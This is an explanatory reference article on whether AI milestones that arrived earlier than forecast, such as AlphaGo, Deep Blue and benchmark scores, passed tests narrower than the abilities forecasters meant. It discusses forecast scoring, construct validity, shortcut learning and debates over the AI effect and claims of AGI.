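# Whether AI milestones counted as early were narrower than forecasters meant

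## What it means for an AI milestone to arrive early

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalled that many experts had expected this to take another decade. AI systems have since reached other milestones sooner than most forecasters expected, including high scores on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions used to compare them) and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

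A milestone can arrive before its forecast date for two reasons. Machines may have gained the ability sooner than the forecaster expected. Or they may have passed a test that required less than the ability the forecaster meant, in which case the ability itself could still be on schedule or late. The question is which of these happened in the well-known cases.

### How a forecast gets a date and a score

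Anyone who predicts when AI will reach a milestone has some ability in mind, which this report calls the target capability. It is often broad and hard to observe. The criterion is the written or customary test people use to judge whether a system has reached the milestone. Forecasters also call it the operationalization or the resolution criterion. In Go, the customary criterion was beating a top professional in a match.

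Forecasters need a criterion because nobody can score a vague forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described the "clairvoyance test" for a good question, which requires that there be no room for argument about the answer once the time is up. "Will China become more aggressive?" and "Will machines understand language by 2030?" both fail this test because someone who said 20% and someone who said 80% can both claim afterwards to have been right.

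When a milestone has a clear criterion, scoring a forecast is simple arithmetic. Tetlock's tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025, so their forecast scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The AI experts gave 8.6%, which scores about 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

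Most AI forecasts quoted as a single year are medians, meaning the year by which a forecaster or group gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) calculated theirs in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* from the answers of 352 machine learning researchers. They asked some respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and asked others for its chance by certain dates. They fitted a smooth probability curve over time to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%.

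Whether a milestone counts as early can depend on which survey answers are used and how they are combined. One item asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The pooled curve reaches 50% after 17.6 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the same survey, reports a plain median of 8.5 years among people asked directly when the probability would reach 50%. The forecast date is therefore about 2034 or about 2025, and a program that achieved this in 2029 could be counted as either early or late.

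A forecaster's median date for a milestone is the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. If forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates. One early arrival is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's judgment. A long run of them is much stronger evidence, unless they all follow from one technical advance.

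### What a precise question can miss

Tetlock complained that it was hard to make the questions in his own forecasting tournaments both rigorous and relevant. Questions that anyone can settle clearly tend to be about small things, such as Spanish bond yields, while policymakers want to know whether the Eurozone will break up. He proposed asking clusters of small questions, each of which slightly changes the odds on the big one.

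*Best practices for question writing*, an undated guide to technical forecasting questions, uses the term "spurious resolutions" for the worst cases, in which events satisfy a question's wording but not its intention. Its example is a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone. Someone who asks this is worried about conflict between states, but the question would also resolve yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone aboard.

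In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that forecasting platforms have to write concrete, checkable criteria for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Any such criteria are narrower than the idea of AGI, so they are easier to meet. The researchers expect this to make the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those from surveys that define AGI more broadly.

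An easy criterion does not by itself make a milestone early. If forecasters take the easy wording literally, they predict an early date, and the milestone arrives on time. The milestone can count as early when forecasters answer a harder question than the one being judged. Tetlock describes a question that asked whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong political views read it as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. Tetlock says the investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways.

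There is good evidence that AI researchers also answer something other than the literal question. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled answer was 45 years. They asked a smaller group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the pooled answer was 122 years. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, as AI Impacts notes, so the second event cannot come after the first. The pooled answers put it 77 years later, so the definitions alone did not determine how respondents answered.

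### Splitting an early arrival into two parts

The accounting that follows is this reference's own, and not a standard tool of forecasting research. Let F be the year that the forecaster gave, R the year in which a system met the criterion, and C the year in which the target capability arrived. Then

F − R = (F − C) + (C − R).

F is the year the milestone was forecast for, R is the year AI passed the test for it, and C is the year AI had the ability itself. The apparent earliness, F − R, is the sum of the real earliness and the definitional gap. The real earliness, F − C, is how many years the ability came before the forecast year, and it is negative if the ability came late. The definitional gap, C − R, is the time between passing the test and having the ability.

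Suppose a forecaster predicts an ability for 2035, a system passes the test for it in 2025, and the ability the forecaster meant arrives in 2031. The milestone looks ten years early, but only four of those years are real earliness. The other six are a definitional gap between passing the test and having the ability. Now suppose the forecast is 2030, a system passes the test in 2024, and the ability arrives in 2033. The definitional gap is nine years, so the milestone looks six years early even though the forecaster was three years too optimistic.

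Often C has not happened yet, and the sum then gives limits instead of exact values. If the ability is still missing in 2026, a forecast of 2035 and a test passed in 2025 imply a definitional gap of more than one year and a real earliness of less than nine years. Nobody can yet say whether that forecast was too early or too late. A forecast of 2025 with a test passed in 2020, however, is already known to have been too early. The apparent earliness is five years and the gap is more than six, so the real earliness is below −1 year, and that limit falls by another year for each year the ability stays missing.

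The equation is true by arithmetic and gives no information about the world until someone puts dates into it. F depends on how the survey asked the question, as the Go item shows. R can also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as dependent on the model, the test version, the prompting method, the computing budget and the judge together, so a change in the budget alone may push a system over a threshold. C is much the hardest of the three to date, because if there were an agreed test for the target capability, forecasters would have used it as the criterion. C is also specific to each forecaster, since two people who gave the same year for the same milestone may have meant different things by it.

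### Loose and strict criteria

A criterion is loose, relative to what a forecaster meant, if a system can meet it without having the target capability. The definitional gap is then positive, and progress looks faster than it is. A criterion is strict if a system can have the capability and still fail to meet it, which makes the gap negative and progress look slower than it is. Suppose the forecast is 2030, the capability arrives in 2028, and no system meets the criterion until 2033. The forecast was two years too cautious about the capability, but the definitional gap is −5 years, so the forecast counts as three years too optimistic (2 + (−5) = −3).

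Strict criteria usually come about by accident, for example when a question sets its threshold at the very end of the scale. *Best practices for question writing* compares asking when machines could automate 100% of jobs with asking about 99.999%. The two dates might be far apart because a few odd occupations (its joking example is "underwater basket weaving") are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. The "every task" wording in the 2016 survey carries some of this risk, though its designers chose a demanding definition deliberately. AI Impacts explains that they feared respondents to earlier surveys had taken "high-level machine intelligence" to mean a fairly low level of performance.

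A milestone can also stay open because few people try to reach it. The guide mentions the computer game Angry Birds, whose yearly AI competition attracted little active interest and saw results decline over the years. The date of a superhuman player then depends on whether a capable team takes up the game, and hardly at all on how difficult it is. To get around this problem, the 2016 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year *if it chose to*. That definition is closer to what most people want to know, but nobody can observe whether a task meets it until a laboratory chooses to try.

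The same criterion can match exactly what one forecaster meant and only loosely what another meant. AlphaGo's victory was what forecasters had in mind if they meant "a program that plays Go better than any human", but it was a loose stand-in if they meant "a program that learns Go about as efficiently as a human". The survey estimated that AlphaGo practised on perhaps a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 games in a lifetime for Lee Sedol.

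### Why the answer matters

A common reason for discounting predictions of powerful AI is that forecasters are habitually too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions, which found that the dates experts gave looked no different from those given by non-experts or those in predictions that had already failed. They also report, from limited data, that people tend to predict AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they are asked.

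*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, holds that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". One of its examples is MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% right by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress then went well beyond what they had allowed for. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on three language benchmarks and the Olympiad, while domain experts gave 24.6%. The participants also expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than happened, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

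AI milestones do not consistently arrive earlier than forecast, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with results and found most of them close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast was clearly too low only on Cybench, a computer security benchmark, where it missed by 20 percentage points. The four surprises in the 2022 tournament were also due in large part to rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

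Even if every milestone arrived early, the criteria might have been narrower than the ability forecasters meant. Only forecasts with precise criteria can be scored, and precise criteria are the most likely to have this gap. If the gap accounts for most of the apparent earliness, the record does little to rebut the charge that forecasters are too optimistic, and it supports the charge where the ability itself arrived later than forecast. If the gap is small, past forecasters were too cautious, and readers who adjust today's forecasts for over-optimism are adjusting them in the wrong direction.

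### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

One view is that the tests were easier than the abilities forecasters had in mind. Forecasters named a test as a stand-in for an ability, and machines passed it without having the rest of that ability. In psychological measurement, such a test has poor construct validity, meaning that it does not measure well the ability it is said to measure. On this view, C − R is large.

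Others blame critics for raising the standard after each success. They point to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. On this view, the gap appears only because people have replaced the original target with a harder one, and under the original target C equals R, or nearly so.

Forecasters may also have meant the test itself but misjudged what passing it would take. Many of them may have relied on a bridging assumption, that no machine could pass a given test without some broader ability. Someone who thinks that only a generally intelligent machine could win at Go will give Go a late date. If a specialized program wins sooner, the forecast about Go was wrong and the milestone is as early as it appears, though the broader ability may be as far off as before.

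These views can each be right about different milestones, or about different forecasters of the same milestone. The first evidence to consider is the forecast's written wording, because its date is fixed. If a requirement was in the text before the machine succeeded, critics did not add it afterward. The wording is weaker evidence of what the forecaster had in mind, given how the 2016 respondents treated tasks and occupations. Altered versions of a test help show whether it measures the target capability, which is called construct validity. If researchers change the names or numbers in a problem without changing how hard it is for a person, a machine with that capability should score about as well as before.

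The dates when systems passed stricter versions of a test help show how early the ability arrived. If systems met a much more demanding version a year or two after the original, the gap between the milestone and C was probably short, and a milestone that looked ten years early was still early by most of that. Practical use comes closest to the ability itself, but it can lag for reasons unrelated to ability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first existence from its deployment and its effects on society, and note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity. Slow uptake alone is therefore poor evidence that C has not arrived. It is much better evidence if people seriously try to use the system for the work and it fails.

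## The view that the tests passed were easier than the ability meant

Anyone who thinks the definitional gap is usually large has to explain how a machine can pass a test without the ability that people need to pass it. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gives the most developed explanation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill (how well a system performs a given task) from intelligence (how efficiently it acquires new skills).

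### Buying skill

Chollet argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it very well must have learned it, using a general ability that would have served for many other skills too. This makes chess a reasonable sign of intelligence in a human. A machine can reach the same level without that ability if its developers build their own knowledge of the game into it or give it enormous amounts of practice. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and neither method makes the machine any better at tasks its developers did not prepare it for.

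A simple lookup table shows how far practice data alone can go. The table stores situations with the right action for each, and in a new situation it takes the action stored for the most similar one. It can generalize only through its rule for judging similarity, which stays the same however much data the table holds. Chollet points out that such a table could master any video game, because developers can generate as many examples of play as they like. More data would raise its score at the game without making it better at anything else.

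Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, except learning new skills across a wide range of problems. Many researchers once assumed otherwise. The AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers hoped that a chess machine would need them too. Chollet replies that humans do use these abilities in chess, and that someone who has them can learn the game, but that building a chess player does not give a machine the general abilities.

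A more recent example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the computer game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found ways within days to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A forecaster who predicted superhuman Dota 2 and meant the full game could fairly say this test was narrower than what they meant.

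Chollet accepts that a task score is the right measure when the task is all anyone wants. He argues only that a high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of broad abilities, so a system with a high score may still have them. To test for broad abilities more directly, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to need little knowledge beyond what humans are born with.

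The definition of intelligence is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Someone who predicted machines that can do most human jobs may not care how the machines learned to do them. If developers gave machines enough separate skills, that forecast would come true even though Chollet would not call the machines intelligent.

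### Tests named after abilities

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes several habits of thought that make people read too much into a passed test. One is assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard in general. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell, a computer scientist, asks for whom it is challenging. The psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades, which children play, was much harder than Go for machines because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

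Another habit is to treat each narrow success as a step toward general intelligence, as people did with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and later with the language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of failed forecasts include the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and several companies' promises of self-driving cars for 2020. If Mitchell is right, the abilities people care about can arrive late even when machines pass the tests early.

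Benchmark names make the problem worse, because researchers tend to name a benchmark after the skill they hope it tests. One example is the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a set of English-language tasks. By 2021 the best models had outscored humans on GLUE and on two well-known reading tests, and news outlets ran headlines saying computers were becoming better readers than people. Mitchell objects that these benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities in their names.

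Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examined how researchers had built such benchmarks. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions and received 30, which they first narrowed down on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing models left room for improvement. Of the eight tasks that Raji and colleagues count, two use single sentences, two involve judging whether sentences are similar, and four involve judging whether one text follows from another. None covers pragmatics, the way meaning depends on context and the speaker's intentions.

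ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognizing objects in pictures, has similar limits. Its makers took the categories almost unchanged from an English-language dictionary database. An analysis of the 2011 version traced 45% of its images to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India. Objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture, which is often not the case in ordinary scenes.

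Raji and colleagues go further than Chollet. They think no fixed dataset can measure a general ability, so adding tasks will not fix the problem, and they would reserve benchmarks for specific, well-defined jobs. However, their evidence is about how benchmark makers and companies described these tests, not what forecasters meant by them. When Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it called this "an important milestone toward general AI", but a forecaster could have predicted a SuperGLUE score without agreeing with that description.

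### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier, because they also test for things that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are assumed to have and that is assumed to affect their test results. Testers must investigate construct validity whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure.

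Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If testers only want to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If they say the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In the example, scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims or social class, which fits anxiety much better than ambition. Similarly, a win at Go is enough to show skill at Go, but anyone who takes it as a sign of general intelligence needs results from other tasks.

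In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide this kind of support. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same 21 questions about each.

| What Bean and colleagues found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
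|---|---|
| Makers defined the ability they meant to measure | 78% |
| Makers gave some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Makers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| Items came only from data that was easy to obtain | 12% |
| Tasks were complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also gives an example of a test that is narrower than it looks. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

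*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which is more than the figures show. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never offered evidence for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly notes, about the 16%, that not every difference reported without an error estimate is noise. Poor validity can also make a test too strict. About 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, which can be hard to follow, so a model might produce the right answer and still be marked wrong. The review gives good reason to distrust benchmark scores, but it does not show that they are usually too high.

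### Shortcuts

One reason to expect tests to exaggerate the abilities of systems that learn from data is that these systems can learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails in more demanding conditions. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to detect grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Ordinary testing will not reveal this, because researchers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training part and a test part, so both parts contain the same accidental patterns.

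Animals also use shortcuts to pass tests. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the different paints, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its performance.

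Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT, a Google language model, did something similar on a test of whether a machine can follow an argument. Each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In an earlier competition, all but one of the systems scored 60% or less, where guessing gives 50%. BERT's best run scored 77%, while untrained people averaged 80%.

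Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to follow the test's arguments. They removed the claims and reasons and gave the model only the pairs of assumptions, which left no argument to follow. Its best score was still 71%. Some words appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones, which the test's makers had overlooked. The strongest cue was "not". In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was right 61% of the time.

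To remove the cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct, so each word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. The new questions should have been no harder for someone who could follow the arguments.

This is about as clear as such evidence gets, but it concerns one small dataset and models from 2019 or earlier. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities. The possibility of a shortcut is a reason to check each result, and some will turn out not to depend on one.

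### McCarthy and Deep Blue

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought chess had become too easy a test years before a machine beat the world champion. In a June 1989 draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, he judged it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would produce such a machine within ten years. The forecast proved right when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

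McCarthy did not expect the win to teach researchers much. The mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and costs little to keep. In a talk published as *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), McCarthy said computer chess had not filled this role because the people working on it were mostly interested in sport or business. The June draft adds that the best results had come from attention to chess-specific detail and more powerful machines. It proposes contests in which programs would solve positions while searching as few moves as possible.

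After the match, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which scientists had bred flies for racing and mainly produced "very fast fruit flies". Human players consider only the promising moves, and often divide the board into parts and think about each separately. Chess programs had largely replaced these methods with computing power. McCarthy suggested imagining a board 8 squares by 32, on which people would play almost as well as before but programs like those of 1997 could not search deeply.

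McCarthy did not habitually belittle machines. In the June 1989 draft, McCarthy welcomes the fact that younger philosophers, having used computers, were less given to dogmatic claims about what computers cannot do "or why it does not count if they do". This is better evidence than the remark often credited to McCarthy, that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. O'Toole (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, could trace that attribution back only to October 2011, after McCarthy's death. McCarthy could object to the AI effect and still think that winning at chess by brute force showed little about intelligence.

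### What the view predicts

If machines pass tests without having the ability the tests are meant to measure, small changes to the tests that would not trouble a person should sharply lower the machines' scores, as happened with BERT. The drop has to be broad, and a few odd mistakes are not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at things people find obvious, so such errors do not by themselves rule out general intelligence. They also argue that excellent results on one type of task do not justify assuming broad ability.

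If the view is right, there should also be a long wait between passing a test and passing a stricter version of it. Chess and Go fit this fairly well. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that Go programs were weak because Go cannot be played well without dividing up the board, and almost 19 years passed between Deep Blue's win and AlphaGo's. But a supporter of the view could say that AlphaGo too got its skill from sheer quantity, by playing a huge number of practice games, and that Go was therefore also too easy a test.

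### Calling a test narrow afterwards

That last move shows the main weakness of the view. Once a machine has passed a test, people can study how it did so and declare that the test only ever required that method. If they can do this every time, no success could count against the view. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noticed people rushing to give assurances that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, just after it had proved many of them wrong. Even IBM said on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, calls this claim inaccurate and typical of a wider habit in the field.

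The objection fails where critics published their complaint before the machine succeeded. McCarthy published his eight years before Deep Blue's win. Chollet wrote in November 2019, 14 months before Microsoft's announcement, that developers could game SuperGLUE because they knew all its tasks in advance. Mitchell wrote after models had beaten the human scores on GLUE, as did Raji and colleagues, so this defence does not cover their criticisms of that benchmark.

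The early date of a complaint counts for less when the complaint would apply to any test. Chollet claims that no single task demonstrates intelligence, and Raji and colleagues claim that no dataset can measure a general ability. Both claims cover every possible benchmark. McCarthy's complaint is stronger evidence because he named what chess programs were missing and proposed a contest that would reward it.

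Even a specific early complaint is evidence only of what that critic meant. McCarthy's shows that he did not raise the standard after Deep Blue won, but other forecasters may have meant the match itself. McDermott told students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best human players. His forecast was about chess, so it was wrong regardless of what McCarthy thought a win would show.

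## The view that critics raised the standard after each success

AI researchers have complained for decades about the AI effect, the habit of denying that a machine's success shows intelligence. McDermott's complaint about the rush to deny Deep Blue's intelligence is one example. If this habit explains the doubts about past milestones, then the milestones counted as early did arrive early.

### Origins of the AI effect

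In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that AI's successes are absorbed into other fields. Once a program works, as happened with speech recognition, its users treat it as an ordinary tool of their trade, and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. The paradox is mostly about which work gets called AI, so it hardly affects forecasts. For example, whether a prediction that machines would transcribe speech by 2010 was correct doesn't depend on what people now call the software.

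The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the magazine *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people say it is just a computation. On this account, people stop counting a success as intelligence when someone explains it, which may be well after the machine succeeds.

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made it famous as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that many people think of intelligence as what makes humans unique, so they decide that anything a machine can do must be something else. The famous wording, like McCorduck's paradox, is about what people call AI. Tesler's own wording describes people changing what they mean by intelligence, which would also change the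 standard they use to judge a forecast.

Deni Ellis Béchard gives a present-day version of this view in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025). A friend of Béchard's imagined showing today's AI to people in 1995, and thought most of them would call it humanlike or even superhuman. The thought experiment rightly focuses on the standard people held before the success, but the friend's answer is a guess. People in 1995 might have been more impressed in the first hour than after a month of relying on the software at work.

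*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that denying machines any real understanding could turn into a "god of the gaps" philosophy, in which the list of things only humans can do keeps shrinking. It also describes a double standard in which observers judge unreliability, uneven abilities, and occasional success by rote or luck more harshly in machines than in people.

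### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current language models have general intelligence. They also argued that much of the resistance to this conclusion comes from asking more of machines than of people.

They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Then, as Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, they set aside four possible requirements. The system does not have to be perfect or cover every field, since no human meets either condition, and it does not have to work the way a human mind does or surpass it.

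The next step concerns evidence. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up, and Chen and colleagues want to treat machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they call the Turing-test level;
- expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields;
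- superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that the best language models have reached the first two. Hardly any humans reach the third, so it cannot be a requirement for general intelligence. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Chen and colleagues spend the rest of the comment answering objections. They respond to critics who say intelligence needs a body by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They answer the claim that intelligence needs goals of its own by arguing that an oracle that spoke only when asked, but always accurately, would still be intelligent. Other critics complain that language models need far more data than children do, and Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that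 level plays as well as one who took a single year. This last reply directly contradicts Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### What the critics replied

Several philosophers replied to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), a post about the comment. Daniel Story objected to the charge of human-centred bias. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias for asking about some of those things, such as controlling a body. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would not fit their definition. His objection weakens the accusation of bias more than it weakens their conclusion, because the definition requires only "almost all" human cognitive tasks.

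Tim Maudlin argued that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. A big enough lookup table could give a good answer to anything typed into it, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin compared judging intelligence to shopping for fruit. In an ordinary grocery, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knows that people have been making convincing fakes should look harder. On this view, it is reasonable to ask more of a machine than of a person, for the same reason that chess skill is stronger evidence of intelligence in a human than in Deep Blue.

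Another reader asked whether any performance would persuade Maudlin, who answered that performance alone never could. Maudlin has therefore not raised the standard, but since no test result could show that a machine had met it, it can't be used to date when an ability arrived.

Alfredo Vannacci's reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), has a similar difficulty. Vannacci argues that humans and language models are not two comparable black boxes. Engineers designed the models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that the mechanism could not fully explain what the system does.

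That is close to the attitude Brooks described. A machine's mechanism in some sense accounts for everything it does, so the condition seems to exclude every machine that people understand. Given a complete science of the brain, the condition would appear to exclude humans too, though Vannacci could answer that humans qualify automatically because the concept of intelligence comes from them. There is also a dispute about how much anyone knows about how the models work. Bergen, who wrote the comment with three co-authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

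In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the most direct reply to the charge that critics raised the standard. They say that Chen and colleagues can announce success only because they have themselves redefined AGI. They cite a 2007 paper in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a similar 2014 account by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. They argue that current models fall short of those standards because they are brittle, sensitive to the wording of a request and dependent on people to set their tasks.

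Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but this does not mean they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident ratings.

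The demand for breadth appeared in print long before the *Nature* comment. The 2007 definition concerns only whether an agent achieves its goals, so it does not include the demand for the right kind of process. That demand has older sources, including the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a system could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is a mix of different abilities and current AI can have it in one sense and lack it in another. The range of answers under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) fits this view. One philosopher thought LLMs had had it for more than two years. Another reader thought it reasonable to set the standard at *peak* human intelligence, and a third wanted to compare machines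 with people who used no more energy and space.

When critics disagree this much, standards can seem to rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of all critics would accept a good conversation as proof of intelligence, and the other half would also want the machine to hold down a job. Once a machine can converse, the first half stops objecting, and only the objections about jobs remain. An observer would wrongly conclude that critics had moved from conversation to jobs. To show that a standard has moved, one has to find the same person, or at least the same group, accepting a test beforehand and rejecting it after a machine passes it.

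### Experiments on ordinary people

Psychologists have tested whether news about AI changes what people value in humans. In research published in 2023, Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI also seemed able to do, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public divided the attributes the same way.

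In the main experiment in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Further experiments, which brought the total to about 5,000 people, tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

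Santoro and Monin named this result the AI effect, but it is only half of what Tesler described. They had expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, and people did not. People who had just read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as people who had read about trees did, whereas Tesler's version implies that they should have considered it less essential.

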